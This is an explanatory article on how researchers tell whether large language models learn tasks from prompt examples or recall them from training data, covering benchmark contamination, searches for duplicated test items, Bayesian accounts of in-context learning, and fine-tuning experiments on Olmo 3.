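# Testing whether large language models learn new skills from a prompt or recall them from training

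## Why a correct answer does not show where a skill came from

A large language model is a neural network that continues text by repeatedly computing a probability for each possible next piece, picking one and adding it to the end. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini all run on such models, and people judge them largely by how many tasks they get right. A model may answer correctly because it learned the task from the instructions and examples in its prompt, or because the same task, perhaps even the same question, appeared in its training text. The score alone rarely shows which happened, so researchers have developed a range of tests to tell the two apart.

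### Training, cutoffs and prompts

What a model has learned is stored in its weights, the billions of numbers that determine its output. Developers set the weights in stages, and the first, pretraining, takes most of the computing power. During pretraining, the model predicts each next token (a word or a fragment of one) in a huge corpus, and a training algorithm adjusts the weights slightly to improve the prediction. *K2-Horizon* (2026) describes one such corpus, which contains 22 trillion tokens of web pages, code, mathematics, scientific papers and text in many languages. The K2 Team at the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence, which wrote the paper, released its data and code along with its models.

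Post-training comes next and uses narrower material. Some of this material is demonstrations for the model to imitate, and some is practice tasks. In a practice task, the model acts in a setting such as a search engine or a simulated computer, a program scores the outcome, and training makes the successful behaviour more likely. Many developers, including the K2 Team, add a stage between pretraining and post-training, with better-chosen text and early examples of the post-training tasks.

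Developers usually announce a training cutoff, the date after which no text is supposed to have entered the training data. Anthropic's *How up-to-date is Claude's training data?* gives January 2026 for the model Claude Fable 5. Such dates are only approximate. Anthropic's *Public Summary of Training Content Claude Opus 5* (2026) lists datasets with varying cutoffs, and some of the data dates from as late as July 2026, the month the company released the model.

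Once training ends, the weights normally stay fixed. A user then steers the model through the prompt, the text it reads before it answers. A zero-shot prompt contains only an instruction. A few-shot prompt adds some solved examples, like this:

> Unscramble each word.
> tca = cat
> odg = dog
> sihf =

A model that continues the prompt with "fish" has solved the task with two examples. Deleting the two solved lines would make the prompt zero-shot. The model's weights don't change while it reads the examples, so any effect they have doesn't carry over to the next prompt. An improvement that comes from examples in the prompt is usually called in-context learning.

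### The question in the GPT-3 paper

The problem in its present form goes back to *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020), which introduced OpenAI's GPT-3. The researchers trained the model on 300 billion tokens and tested it on dozens of tasks, typically with 10 to 100 examples in a few-shot prompt. The examples often helped a great deal. On WebQuestions, a set of factual questions that GPT-3 had to answer without looking anything up, accuracy rose from 14.4% with no examples to 25.3% with one and 41.5% with many.

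A solved example about one fact seldom contains the fact that the next question asks for, so most of the extra correct answers must have come from knowledge already in the weights. The examples presumably showed GPT-3 what sort of question to expect and how to phrase a reply. Brown and colleagues interpret the result in a similar way, suggesting that the questions or the style of their answers were unfamiliar to the model and that it adapted to them.

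"Language Models are Few-Shot Learners," the paper that introduced GPT-3, says in its discussion of limitations that it is unclear whether few-shot prompting teaches a model a new task "from scratch" or helps it identify a task it learned in training. The paper describes a spectrum of possibilities. At one end, the training data contains examples just like those in the test. Further along, the model knows the task in another format, or knows a broad skill such as question answering and adapts to a particular style. At the far end, it learns an entirely new skill. Different tasks may fall at different points on this spectrum. According to the paper, unscrambling words and using made-up ones are likely to be new skills, while translation must come from pretraining. The paper adds that what humans learn from scratch is also unclear. It deliberately uses "in-context learning" for the whole range,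 so the term does not imply that a model has acquired anything new.

### One score, many explanations

The difficulty is one of inference, and a little algebra makes it plain. Suppose that a model has already met some share *e* of the items in a test. It answers a fraction *r* of those correctly, and a fraction *n* of the items that are new to it. Its score is then

*S* = *e* × *r* + (1 − *e*) × *n*

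The tester observes *S* and wants to know *n*. But *e* and *r* are hidden too, which leaves one equation with three unknowns.

Suppose two models both score 80% on a test. Model A saw none of the test items in training and works out 80% of them from the prompt. Model B saw three quarters of the items in training and gets all of those right, but only 20% of the rest, for a total of 0.75 × 100% + 0.25 × 20% = 80%. On an equally difficult task that is new to both, model A would still score 80%, but model B would score only 20%. A longer test of the same kind would not reveal this difference, because more questions would only make the estimate of the score, *S*, more precise. If earlier exposure never hurts, accuracy on new items, *n*, cannot exceed *S*, but it could still be anywhere from zero to 80%.

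In practice, exposure also comes in degrees. *Measuring AI Reasoning* (Nwadike, Iklassov and colleagues, 2026) describes a hypothetical model that has seen three school mathematics problems of a certain type, and another that has seen 10,000. The fourth problem may demand actual reasoning, while the 10,001st may need little more than "muscle memory", even though neither appeared in training. Much of *n*, the score on items a model has never seen, can therefore come from long practice on similar items, so removing every question the model has seen would solve only part of the problem.

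A correct answer does occasionally show where it came from. *Why Large Language Models Fail at Tabular Prediction* (2026) describes an experiment on well-known tables of data whose rows belong to labelled classes, such as measurements of iris flowers sorted by species. The researchers withheld every row of one class, put the remaining rows in the prompt, and asked the model to label the withheld ones. The correct label never appeared in the prompt, so a method that works only from the prompt must score about zero, as eight conventional statistical methods did. But the language model recovered the original labels almost perfectly for the iris table and for another on breast cancer, so those labels must have come from training.

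Anthropic described a stranger case in its system card (the technical report that accompanies a release) for Claude Opus 4.5, a 2025 model. The question came from the AIME, an American mathematics competition, and asked for the sum of the numerator and denominator of a certain probability. Near the end of its working, the model subtracted one possibility too many and got 27,903/32,768. The numerator and denominator add up to 60,671, but the model gave the correct answer, 237. Anthropic took this as a sign of memorisation, and a search of the training data found rephrased AIME questions and their solutions.

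If the model had made no mistake, or had not shown its working, the same answer, 237, would have looked like competent mathematics. Most correct answers contain no such clue about where the skill came from.

### Why developers are unsure what a model has seen

Even a model's developer may not know the value of *e*, partly because the training corpus is so large. The *Laguna M.1/XS.2 Technical Report* (2026) reports more than 30 trillion tokens for each of its two models, a hundred times as many as GPT-3 was trained on. Nobody can read that much text, so developers use software to search for overlaps with known tests, but the searches have gaps. Brown and colleagues tried to remove such overlaps before training GPT-3, but a bug left some in place, and retraining the model would have cost too much. The K2 Team scanned its data against 208 benchmarks (standard sets of test questions) but deleted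 matching documents only for the 18 on which it reports results. An outsider who tests the models on one of the other benchmarks has to allow for any matches left in the training data.

Wording is a harder obstacle than size. These searches look for runs of identical words, and the K2 Team says its method will not find paraphrased or translated test questions. AIME questions remained in Anthropic's training data for this reason, despite a targeted effort to remove them. A reworded copy, which researchers call a semantic duplicate, can raise a score as much as an exact copy if it teaches the model how to solve the problem. Memorisation does not depend on exact copies either. *Beyond the Black Box* (Gan, Ren and colleagues, 2026), a survey of theory about language models, describes research on "mosaic memory", in which a model pieces a passage together from several partly overlapping ones.

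Developers now produce reworded text in bulk. About 10 trillion tokens of K2-Horizon's pretraining text are synthetic, meaning other models wrote them. The *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* (2026) describes more than 8 trillion synthetic tokens, including roughly 6.5 trillion tokens of rephrased web text. If an original page quoted a test question, the rephrased version may keep the problem but change the wording, so a search for the question would miss it. The K2 Team also trained on question-and-answer pairs that another developer had machine-generated from English web pages and translated into other languages. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Sonnet 5 lists data generated by other models among its sources, and that data may repeat material from those models' own training.

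Post-training adds a more direct route, because practice tasks with checkable answers closely resemble test questions and sometimes are test questions. *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization* (Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues, 2026) searched the data behind Olmo 3, a model whose developers publish their training material. The part meant for graded practice contained at least 49.5% of the test set of ZebraLogic, a logic-puzzle benchmark on which the developers report a score. The developers had run the usual checks. The error came to light because outsiders could search the data, and the developers have since corrected it.

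Tests can also enter training data through conversations. Anthropic's summary of the training data for Claude Opus 5 lists chats and coding sessions from users who allow their use, so a researcher who pastes a private test into a chat with that setting on may be adding it to the training data.

Outsiders usually have no access to a model's training data, so they cannot search it. The European Union's AI Act requires developers to publish a summary of the content they trained on. AIAL's *GPAI Training Transparency*, a public tracker, found 80 such summaries and listed 46 models for which it could find none. Even a published summary is of little use to a tester. Nobody can look up a test question in the one for Claude Opus 5, which gives the amount of text as more than 10 trillion tokens and names a few large sources such as Common Crawl, an archive of web pages.

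Indirect checks give some evidence of whether a model saw the test questions in training. One can search the public web for the questions, but *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (2026) compared such searches with the models' behaviour and concluded that they considerably underestimate what closed models have memorised. One can also look for statistical traces of familiarity in a model's output, but these are often weak, according to the evaluations collected in *Obscuring Data Contamination Through Translation* (2026). A clean result from any of these checks makes exposure less likely but does not rule it out. *Shortcuts or Memorisation?* (2026) found no link in its checks between exposure and how well models coped with altered questions. It interprets this as evidence against memorisation as the main explanation, but not as proof that the models had never seen the benchmarks.

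### Who needs to know

Whether a model learned a skill from the prompt or recalled it from training does not matter for every use. Recall is enough for drafting standard contracts, because new contracts will resemble earlier ones. But forecasting how a model will do on new work, such as a codebase that no outsider has seen, requires knowing *n*, and we have only an upper bound on it.

In assessments of dangerous capabilities, whether a model relies on recall matters more for some risks than for others. Anthropic's risk assessments begin with capability tests, and they separate help with known chemical and biological weapons from help with novel ones. For known weapons, recall alone is worrying because novices lack the published knowledge. For novel weapons, a high score that rests on recall would overstate the danger. A low score on unfamiliar problems would be partly reassuring.

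The difference between learning and recall matters most to scientists who study learning, because they want to know how a network with fixed weights can pick up a rule from a prompt. Every recalled answer they count as learned is an error in their data.

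## Deciding what would count as learning from the prompt

Suppose a tester invents an operation, gives two solved cases in a prompt and leaves a third for the model to finish:

> 3 ⋆ 4 = 9
> 5 ⋆ 1 = 10
> 2 ⋆ 6 =

The rule, which the prompt does not state, is *a* ⋆ *b* = 2*a* + *b* − 1, so the correct answer to 2 ⋆ 6 is 4 + 6 − 1 = 9. If the model writes 9, it may have remembered the answer, recognised a rule it already knew, built a new rule from familiar arithmetic, or learned something that training never supplied. Evidence for one of these claims may be irrelevant to another, so the tester has to choose which one to test before writing the questions.

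### Four explanations of one answer

Recall means that training stored the answer, or a close variant of it. Nwadike and colleagues define memorisation narrowly, as near-exact reproduction of a sequence of tokens, which typically fails when the wording changes more than slightly. An invented symbol gives limited protection against recall, because exercises that define an odd symbol and ask for one value are common in school and competition mathematics. The tester can check for recall with a no-context control, which deletes the two solved cases and asks the same questions again. Nothing in the prompt then points to the rule, so a model that still answers correctly must have learned the answers in training. Unusual numbers also help, because few texts can contain the line 47 ⋆ 308 = 401.

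In task recognition, the model has already learned the rule in training, and the examples only indicate which rule to use. Testing with unusual numbers can't reveal this, since a rule learned in training works on any numbers. The effect of extra examples is more informative. In *Unveiling In-Context Learning*, Zhao, Fu and colleagues (2024) tested eight models with up to 40 billion weights. On tasks that the models recognised, such as naming a country's capital, one solved example raised accuracy well above what an instruction alone achieved, and further examples added very little. The researchers also found signs of recognition inside the network. Partway through its layers, a model given pairs like "France, Paris" ranked the word "capital" first among all possible tokens, although the prompt did not contain it. When they replaced the cities with "foo" and "bar", this sign of recognition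 disappeared.

Recombination also uses skills learned in training, but combines them in a new way. A model may never have seen 2*a* + *b* − 1 and still know how to double, add and subtract one. Ye, Jia and Ren (2025), in *Function Induction and Task Generalization*, studied a similar case, "off-by-one addition", where 1 + 1 = 3 and 2 + 2 = 5. All six models they tested improved as the number of examples grew. In Google's Gemma-2 9B, the early layers seemed to compute the ordinary sum, and some attention heads (components that carry information between positions in the text) then added one. When the researchers replaced the output of six of these heads with their output during ordinary addition, accuracy on the off-by-one task fell from 86% to zero, and the model gave the ordinary sum every time. Replacing the output of six random heads changed little. As recombination predicts, the model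 could still do ordinary addition once the extra step was removed.

Few testers can inspect a model's internals like this. From the outside, the signs of recombination are that the model's success on the whole task depends on its success on the parts, and that its errors increase with the number of parts.

Task learning requires the prompt to supply a rule or mapping that training did not. Arbitrary labels test this better than the ⋆ test, in which every step of the rule is elementary arithmetic. Gao and Gao (2026), in *A Circuit for In-Context Learning*, gave models a list of sentences, with "foo" after the pleasant ones and "bar" after the complaints, and asked them to label a new sentence. Training could not have taught this use of "foo", and swapping the labels throughout the prompt reversed the models' answers.

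Gao and Gao also traced the mechanism in three models with three to four billion weights. At each label, the middle layers record what kind of sentence came before it. When the new sentence arrives, later layers find the labels that followed the same kind of sentence and copy them into the answer. The models learn which label goes with which kind of sentence entirely from the prompt, but their ability to tell a compliment from a complaint comes from training. Even this clean case of task learning is therefore partly recognition.

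A model can also be right for reasons that fit none of the four claims. The answer to 2 ⋆ 6 happens to be the answer to 3 ⋆ 4 as well, so a model could simply have copied it from two lines above. Ye and colleagues guarded against this by excluding any question whose answer appeared among the examples. Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *From Copying to Composition*, designed a test that exposes copying. Their prompts define word endings and then combine them, like this:

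> big trum = trum-or
> many pab = pab-nak
> big one zud = zud-or-um
> big many wug =

Applying the definitions gives "wug-or-nak", whereas copying the ending of the closest example gives "wug-or-um". The full prompts define two more endings and show two more combinations. Of 17 models, six strongly preferred the copied answer, eight strongly preferred the correct one, and three fell in between. Size did not determine which answer a model preferred. Pythia-12B copied the ending, while the much smaller Qwen3-1.7B combined the definitions.

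Familiar rules can also give the right answer by coincidence, so an overall score can hide how often a model wrongly uses them. For example, 1 ⋆ 6 is 7, which is also 1 + 6, and 2 ⋆ 3 is 6, which is also 2 × 3. Ye and colleagues found the same problem with addition in base 8, where a sum that needs no carrying has the same answer as in base 10. Gemma-2 got nearly all of those sums right. On sums that did need carrying, it gave the base-10 answer in 68% or 83% of trials, depending on the kind of carry.

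A better question for the ⋆ test would be 4 ⋆ 7, because the answer, 14, is neither the sum nor the product of 4 and 7 and does not appear in the prompt. The model's answer of 9 to 2 ⋆ 6 does not by itself support any of the four claims.

### Choosing among rules the model already knows

Even with a better question, two examples do not determine the rule. The formula 16 − *a* − *b* also turns 3 and 4 into 9, and 5 and 1 into 10, but it gives 5 for 4 ⋆ 7. Infinitely many other formulas fit both examples. A model that answers 14 must therefore favour 2*a* + *b* − 1 for some reason outside the prompt. Statisticians call this preference a prior, the probability a learner gives each possibility before seeing the evidence.

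Xie, Liang and colleagues (2021) built a theory on this idea in *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference*. Much training text follows hidden patterns. A biography, for instance, tends to move from a name to a nationality to an occupation, and a model predicts the next word better if it can infer that it is reading a biography. The lines "Albert Einstein was German" and "Mahatma Gandhi was Indian" in a prompt lead GPT-3 to make the same inference, so it continues "Marie Curie was" with "Polish".

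Let θ stand for a task that the model might be facing. The probability it gives to an answer *y* to a question *x* is then

*p*(*y* | *x*, prompt) = Σ<sub>θ</sub> *p*(*y* | *x*, θ) × *p*(θ | prompt)

The first factor is the probability of the answer if θ is the task, and the second is the weight on θ given the examples. The formula multiplies the two for every possible task and sums the results. By Bayes' rule, the weights sum to one, and each is proportional to the task's prior, which pretraining has fixed, times the probability of the examples under that task.

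Suppose the model has only two candidate rules for ⋆. Pretraining has given the correct rule, 2*a* + *b* − 1, a prior of 0.01 and ordinary addition a prior of 0.99. Each example is ten times as probable under the correct rule. (The ratio would be infinite if the model assigned no probability to misprints.) The odds on the correct rule start at 1 to 99 and rise tenfold with each example, to 10 to 99, 100 to 99 and 1,000 to 99. Its probability therefore starts at 0.01 and is 0.09, 0.50 and 0.91 after one, two and three examples respectively.

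If the model answers in proportion to these weights, its accuracy on questions where the two rules disagree rises from 1% to 91% after three examples. The model had already learned both rules before the prompt, and the examples only moved weight from one to the other. A rising accuracy curve can therefore look like fast learning when it comes from task recognition alone.

The steepness of such a curve depends on the examples as well as the model. In *Out of Support, Not Out of Reach*, Tong, Zeng and Zhang (2026) note that "Japan → Tokyo" and "France → Paris" fit both "name the capital" and "name the largest city". Each example is equally probable under the two tasks, so neither gains weight over the other. "Australia → Sydney" and "Turkey → Istanbul" rule out capitals. In one experiment, models had to name the sport associated with a country. Qwen3-235B got 20% right with eight ambiguous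 examples and 60% with eight that pointed clearly to one rule. A flat curve may therefore reflect badly chosen examples rather than an inability to learn.

To test the theory, Xie and colleagues trained small models on artificial text that they had generated from five hidden patterns. When prompts followed one of these patterns, accuracy rose with the number of examples. In-context learning failed when prompts followed new patterns, so these models could select a task they had seen in training but not learn a new one.

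Large models do not follow Bayes' rule exactly, so the worked numbers above are an idealisation. *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?* (Falck, Wang and Holmes, 2024) tested one consequence of the rule, the martingale property. If the order of the examples carries no information, a Bayesian forecaster cannot expect its forecast to drift in a particular direction, because its forecast already accounts for any foreseeable change. The paper found violations of this property, and the models' uncertainty also failed to shrink as it should with more data. It concluded that in-context learning is not Bayesian. The warning about rising curves still holds, since it requires only that examples shift weight among known rules in roughly the right direction.

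### Theories with two modes

In the example with two rules, the model can only choose between them. *Dual Operating Modes of In-Context Learning* (Lin and Lee, 2024) describes a setting in which the model can also adjust what it learned in training. The paper builds on a distinction between task recognition and task learning that Jane Pan and colleagues drew in 2023. In its simple tasks, the answer is the input multiplied by an unknown slope, plus some noise. The slopes of the training tasks form clusters, each spread around a typical value. Examples in the prompt change the weight on each cluster, much as in the calculation above, and also move the centre of each cluster towards the slope implied by the examples. Lin and Lee call the result task retrieval when the change in weights dominates, and task learning when the movement of the centres does.

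The movement is easy to compute in the simplest case, where every input is 1. If *w* is the centre that training set, *m* the average answer in the prompt and *k* the number of examples, the new centre is

(*w* + *k*δ*m*) / (1 + *k*δ)

δ is the variance of the slopes within a cluster divided by the variance of the noise. With *w* = 1, *m* = 2 and δ = 0.1, the centre moves to 1.17 after two examples, 1.5 after ten and 1.91 after a hundred. When training tasks are tightly clustered, δ is small, so a short prompt mostly selects a cluster, and only a long one overrides what the model learned in training.

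Lin and Lee saw a similar shift in GPT-4. They gave it solved examples of "biased addition", which follows a different rule from ordinary addition, and counted how often its answers matched each rule.

| Solved cases in the prompt | Ordinary sum | Biased sum |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 25% | 0% |
| 1 | 64% | 2% |
| 2 | 66% | 4% |
| 4 | 51% | 40% |
| 8 | 21% | 76% |
| 16 | 15% | 83% |

The first two examples mainly made GPT-4 more likely to apply the wrong rule, because they showed that the task resembled addition, which it knew well. A tester who stopped at two examples would have reported that the model could not learn the new rule, and one who tested only with 16 would not have seen that the model moved toward the wrong rule first.

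A single example can also lead a model to do the wrong task. Lin and Lee showed GPT-3.5 the question "What is the color of apple?" with its Korean translation, followed by the same question about a banana. Instead of translating, the model replied in Korean that bananas are yellow.

The same theory weakens a popular argument for recognition. In earlier experiments, random labels on the examples barely hurt accuracy, which suggested that models use examples only to identify the task. But those experiments stopped at 32 examples. Lin and Lee found that random labels increased errors when prompts were longer, as one would expect if the models had begun to learn from the labels.

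Theories from 2025 keep the two stages but tie them more closely to training. *In-Context Learning Is Provably Bayesian Inference* (2025) reports that small transformers, the type of network behind today's language models, identify the right family of tasks after a few examples, and that the remaining error comes mainly from uncertainty within the task. *How Does the Pretraining Distribution Shape In-Context Learning?* (2025) proves that the weight on possible tasks concentrates around the true one at a rate that depends on the mix of tasks in pretraining.

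*In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally* (2025) describes a model as a blend of two predictors, one that memorises the training tasks and one that generalises beyond them. Pretraining sets the balance by trading off how well each predictor fits the data against how complex it is, and the balance changes as training goes on. If this is right, the same prompt can produce recognition in one version of a model and learning in another, so a tester cannot assume that a result for one version holds for the next.

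### Is the difference only one of degree?

Lin and Lee's model can learn a new skill only if the skill had some prior probability. But every learner needs priors, so one could object to the whole attempt to separate learning from recall. No human or machine could get from 3 ⋆ 4 = 9 and 5 ⋆ 1 = 10 to a single rule without favouring some formulas over others. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) makes the general point that the prior over tasks determines what a few examples can teach. François Chollet's definition of intelligence, as efficiency in acquiring new skills given one's priors and experience, also assumes prior knowledge. If learning always means narrowing down possibilities that the learner already allowed for, it differs from recall only in selecting from a longer list.

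The arithmetic supports this up to a point. If the prior of the correct rule falls from one in a hundred to one in a million, it takes six examples instead of two to bring its weight to about 0.50, but selecting does not turn into learning at any point along this scale.

However, the scale breaks down when a task's prior weight is zero. No number of examples can raise that weight, because zero multiplied by anything is zero. Xie and colleagues exclude this case by assuming that the task belongs to the family of tasks seen in pretraining. If a model succeeded on a task with zero prior weight, selection among whole tasks could not explain its success.

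In *What Do Language Models Learn in Context?*, Li, Hou and colleagues (2024) came close to testing this with Meta's Llama 2. They took ordinary classification tasks, such as judging whether a review is positive, and replaced the labels with arbitrary tokens, creating tasks that had almost certainly never occurred in training. With 32 examples in the prompt, the largest model scored above 80% on average, so it was not choosing from a fixed list of whole tasks.

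The researchers then kept the original labels and instead scrambled the words of the reviews with a similar substitution. A simple statistical classifier still learned something from the scrambled examples, scoring about 50% where guessing would score 41%. Llama 2 stayed near or below chance. Li and colleagues conclude that it has no general learning procedure of the kind some theorists had proposed. They think it combines known tasks, classifying the review as usual and then translating the label. Its scores on the altered tasks correlated with its scores on translating the labels alone, which supports this explanation.

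That correlation was modest, between 0.34 and 0.42. The scrambling result can also be read more narrowly. Scrambled text prevents the model from using anything it knows about language, so the experiment is evidence only against learning without useful priors, which is impossible anyway according to the objection.

Tong and colleagues show that a model can also carry out a task with zero prior by combining tasks it knows into a chain of steps. In their analysis, the final error is at most the sum of the steps' errors, so three steps that each fail 5% of the time would together fail at most 15% of the time. But in an experiment on seven-digit addition, a plan that relied on steps the model could not perform reliably did worse than answering directly.

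Success on an unprecedented task is therefore evidence that the model can at least recombine what it already knows. A tester who wants to claim more has to show that the model could not have succeeded by combining familiar parts. But the task cannot exclude prior knowledge entirely, because then there would be nothing to generalise. Suppose the answers to ⋆ came from a random table. No learner could work out an entry it had not seen, so the tester could only ask for entries already in the prompt, which a model can answer by copying.

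Learning theory offers a definition that avoids the question of priors. *Is In-Context Learning Learning?* (de Wynter, 2025) adapts "probably approximately correct" learning, a framework Leslie Valiant introduced in 1984. A learner sees examples drawn from one distribution. It has learned the task if, with at least a chosen probability, its error rate on new inputs stays below a chosen bound, even when those inputs come from another distribution. The definition does not restrict how the learner does this or require it to store anything, so in-context learning can qualify. In de Wynter's experiments, however, in-context learning was fragile when the new inputs differed from the examples.

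By this standard, a model that only recalls or copies answers has not learned ⋆, because it would fail on 47 ⋆ 308. But a model that recognises a rule it already knows would pass easily, since the rule gives the right answer for every input. Generalisation to new inputs is therefore necessary to show task learning, but far from sufficient.

The last thing to vary is the task itself. *From Approximation to Emergence* treats generalisation across prompts and generalisation across tasks as different problems. *High-Dimensional Statistics* (2026) similarly separates "retrieval-based" in-context learning, which handles new examples of tasks from pretraining, from "true" in-context learning, which handles tasks that pretraining did not include. To confirm the second kind strictly, researchers need a list of the training tasks. Some, such as Allan Raventós and colleagues, get one by training small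 models themselves.

A tester without such a list can still make it implausible that the model is selecting from stored rules. The rule for ⋆ could be *pa* + *qb* + *r*, with the three coefficients drawn at random from the whole numbers between −999 and 999. That gives nearly eight billion possible rules, too many for a training corpus to plausibly cover one by one. Three well-chosen examples are enough to determine the coefficients. A model that reliably finds them has learned those numbers from the prompt, although its training presumably covered formulas of this form.

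The objection is correct that there is no sharp line between selecting and learning, but the four claims are still useful because they predict different results when the examples, the inputs or the rule change. Anyone who claims that a model learned from the prompt should also specify whether it learned the meaning of a symbol, the coefficients of a rule or the form of the rule. The last column of the table below lists results that are compatible with at least one rival explanation.

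| Claim | Evidence needed | Evidence often wrongly offered |
|---|---|---|
| Recall | Correct answers persist without the examples and fail when the numbers or wording change | A high score on a published test; failure on a harder version of it |
| Task recognition | The model can already apply the rule when the prompt names it, and one or two clear examples bring nearly all of the gain | Little harm from random labels in a short prompt |
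| Recombination | The model can do each part alone, and its success on the whole follows its success on the parts | A correct answer on a task that merely looks new |
| Task learning | With examples but not without them, the model succeeds on new inputs for many randomly drawn rules, on questions where copying and familiar rules give other answers | A rising curve; an invented symbol; correct answers to new inputs for a single rule |

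## Searching the training data for the task

The most direct way to check for recall is to search the training data for the task. This requires an open corpus, but a match then shows exactly what the model could have learned. In a thorough search, researchers look first for identical wording, then for similar content, and finally judge whether the training text teaches how to answer the test question.

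### From matching words to matching methods

An n-gram is a run of *n* consecutive words or tokens. A program can search for a test question by looking up each of the question's n-grams in the training text. OpenAI looked for matching runs of 13 words for GPT-3 and matching strings of 50 characters for GPT-4. Spiesberger and colleagues, who found the ZebraLogic puzzles in Olmo 3's data, also surveyed nine model releases and found that developers reported n-gram lengths from 10 to 20. Of those releases, only Google's report on Gemini 2.5 mentioned a search by meaning, and it gave no details.

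Searching for short matching passages flags harmless documents that share a stock phrase, while searching for long ones misses copies with small edits. Li and Flanigan (2024) warn in *Task Contamination* that plain text search may fail even on a public corpus, because the same examples can appear in different file formats.

Rewording defeats windows of any length. One exercise in MBPP, a benchmark of short Python problems, reads "Write a function to find the volume of a sphere." Its match in the Olmo 3 data is a tiny function called VolSphere in a C-like language, with no explanatory text at all. (The function is also wrong, because such languages round 4/3 down to 1.)

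An embedding search can find such pairs. An embedding model turns each passage into a long list of numbers, so that passages with similar content get similar lists. The usual measure of closeness between two lists *a* and *b* is cosine similarity,

cos(*a*, *b*) = (*a* · *b*) / (|*a*| |*b*|)

which is 1 when the lists point in the same direction and near 0 when they have little in common. The program ranks the training passages by their similarity to each test item. This works across wordings and programming languages, but a high score may only mean that two passages share a topic. Among the programming problems that Spiesberger and colleagues checked, almost no pair with a similarity below 0.35 was a duplicate. Above 0.8, between 60% and 85% were.

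A judge, usually another language model, reads the closest pairs of training and test items and decides whether learning to solve the training item would be enough to solve the test item. The training item may state the same task or a more general one, or supply the key insight. For example, one MBPP exercise is to find the largest difference between the number of 0s and 1s in any stretch of a binary string. The judge matched it to a problem about finding the largest sum of any stretch of a list of numbers. A solution to the second problem also solves the first if each 0 counts as +1 and each 1 as −1, but the model being tested still has to think of that substitution.

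### What the search of Olmo 3 found

Spiesberger and colleagues embedded all of Olmo 3's post-training data and a random 1% of its pretraining data, about 260 gigabytes of text. For each programming problem, they kept the most similar 0.1% of passages in each of five datasets and had Google's Gemini 3 Flash judge 100 from each. A stronger model, Gemini 3 Pro, rechecked the pairs that Flash had accepted.

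They found at least one semantic duplicate for every MBPP exercise and for 76% of the problems from CodeForces, a site for programming competitions. The closest match was a duplicate for only 28% of the CodeForces problems, so a search that stopped there would have missed the duplicates for another 48%.

Spiesberger and colleagues labelled 190 pairs by hand to check the first judge. It accepted at least 96% of the pairs they considered exact or equivalent, but missed 30% of the CodeForces pairs in which the training problem was a more general version of the test problem. They conclude that their figures are lower bounds.

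That is plausible for CodeForces, where the judge accepted none of the unrelated pairs. The MBPP figure is less certain, because the judge wrongly accepted about 5% of the non-duplicates. If its errors were independent, an exercise with 100 unrelated matches would have a 99% chance of at least one false hit (1 − 0.95<sup>100</sup>). The claim about every exercise therefore holds only if the second judge caught such errors. But false hits can't explain the overall rate, since about 40% of the MBPP matches counted as duplicates.

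The researchers found no duplicates of MuSR, a benchmark that includes long murder mysteries, but they searched only 1% of the pretraining text. If the full corpus contained 50 duplicates of one mystery, a 1% sample would miss all of them about 61% of the time (0.99<sup>50</sup>).

They then rebuilt several developers' decontamination methods, which are meant to remove test material before training, and ran them on the confirmed duplicates. GPT-4's method did best, removing 6.5% of the CodeForces duplicates but only 0.3% of the MBPP ones. Anthropic's method for Claude Opus 4.5 removed 0.8% and 0.04%. All the methods together, including some standard baselines, removed 10.9% and 0.6%. The Olmo team's filtering had already missed these duplicates, so the same methods would presumably remove a larger share from raw text.

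Many of the pairs the filters missed contain different problems that the same algorithm solves. These make up 63% of the CodeForces pairs and 43% of the MBPP pairs, while paraphrases in the same language make up only 10% and 19%, respectively.

It is debatable whether a shared algorithm counts as contamination. A student who learned to find the largest sum in a list and then applied the method to a string of 0s and 1s would have transferred a skill. A match of this kind makes recombination or task recognition more likely, but it is poor evidence that the model recalled an answer.

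### Whether duplicates raise scores

Finding a duplicate does not show that it helped the model, so Spiesberger and colleagues measured the effect. They fine-tuned Olmo 3 (gave it a short round of further training) on duplicates of half the items in a benchmark, then tested it on the original items from both halves. Claude Opus 4.5 wrote the worked solutions for the training examples. As a control, they trained other copies of the model on the non-duplicate passages most similar to the test items. The table gives accuracy in per cent, first for the half with duplicates in training and then for the unseen half.

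| Benchmark | Before | Exact duplicates | Semantic duplicates | Similar non-duplicates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MuSR | 66.0 | 87.9 / 87.3 | 85.8 / 86.2 | 68.6 |
| MBPP | 46.4 | 63.0 / 48.8 | 55.1 / 53.6 | 48.8 |
| ZebraLogic | 36.9 | 48.4 / 43.4 | 39.2 / 36.2 | 22.9 |

On MuSR, the model gained about 20 points on both halves, whether the duplicates were exact or semantic. Its score on TrueDetective, a related benchmark of detective stories, stayed at about 28%. Spiesberger and colleagues call this pattern shallow generalisation, meaning that the model improves on unseen items from the same benchmark but not on related benchmarks.

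The other two benchmarks fit the pattern less well. On MBPP, exact copies mostly helped with the items the model had seen, while semantic duplicates helped with both the seen and unseen halves. The semantic duplicates also raised the model's score on HumanEval, another programming benchmark, from 55% to 67%, so the gain was not limited to MBPP. On ZebraLogic, only exact copies helped much, and the most heavily altered duplicates lowered accuracy to 28%. Olmo 3 had already trained on about half of ZebraLogic, so many of the "unseen" puzzles were not new to it.

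The researchers acknowledge that their related benchmarks are imperfect. Olmo 3 scores close to chance on TrueDetective, and the benchmark paired with ZebraLogic consists of science questions. They regard the flat scores there as only weak evidence that the skill did not transfer. On MuSR, the comparison with similar non-duplicates can't show whether practice on other murder mysteries would have helped just as much, because the closest passages in the corpus reached a similarity of only about 0.4 and none resembled a MuSR mystery.

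A second experiment used a more realistic proportion of duplicates. For MBPP, about 40% of the 0.1% of passages closest to each test item were duplicates, or about 4 in every 10,000 training examples. The researchers took 10,000 ordinary post-training examples and replaced 500 of them with semantic duplicates of 125 MuSR mysteries, four for each. After ten passes through the data, three models had the following accuracies on the other 125 mysteries, which had no duplicates.

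| Model | No duplicates | Semantic duplicates | Exact duplicates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3 7B | 51.0% | 62.4% | 51.2% |
| Qwen3 8B | 59.0% | 68.9% | 65.6% |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 63.3% | 74.7% | 75.0% |

Semantic duplicates raised scores on unseen items by 10 to 11 points. The result for Olmo 3 is the least certain, because its two versions were level after five passes and part of the later gap arose when the version without duplicates fell from 57.4% to 51.0%.

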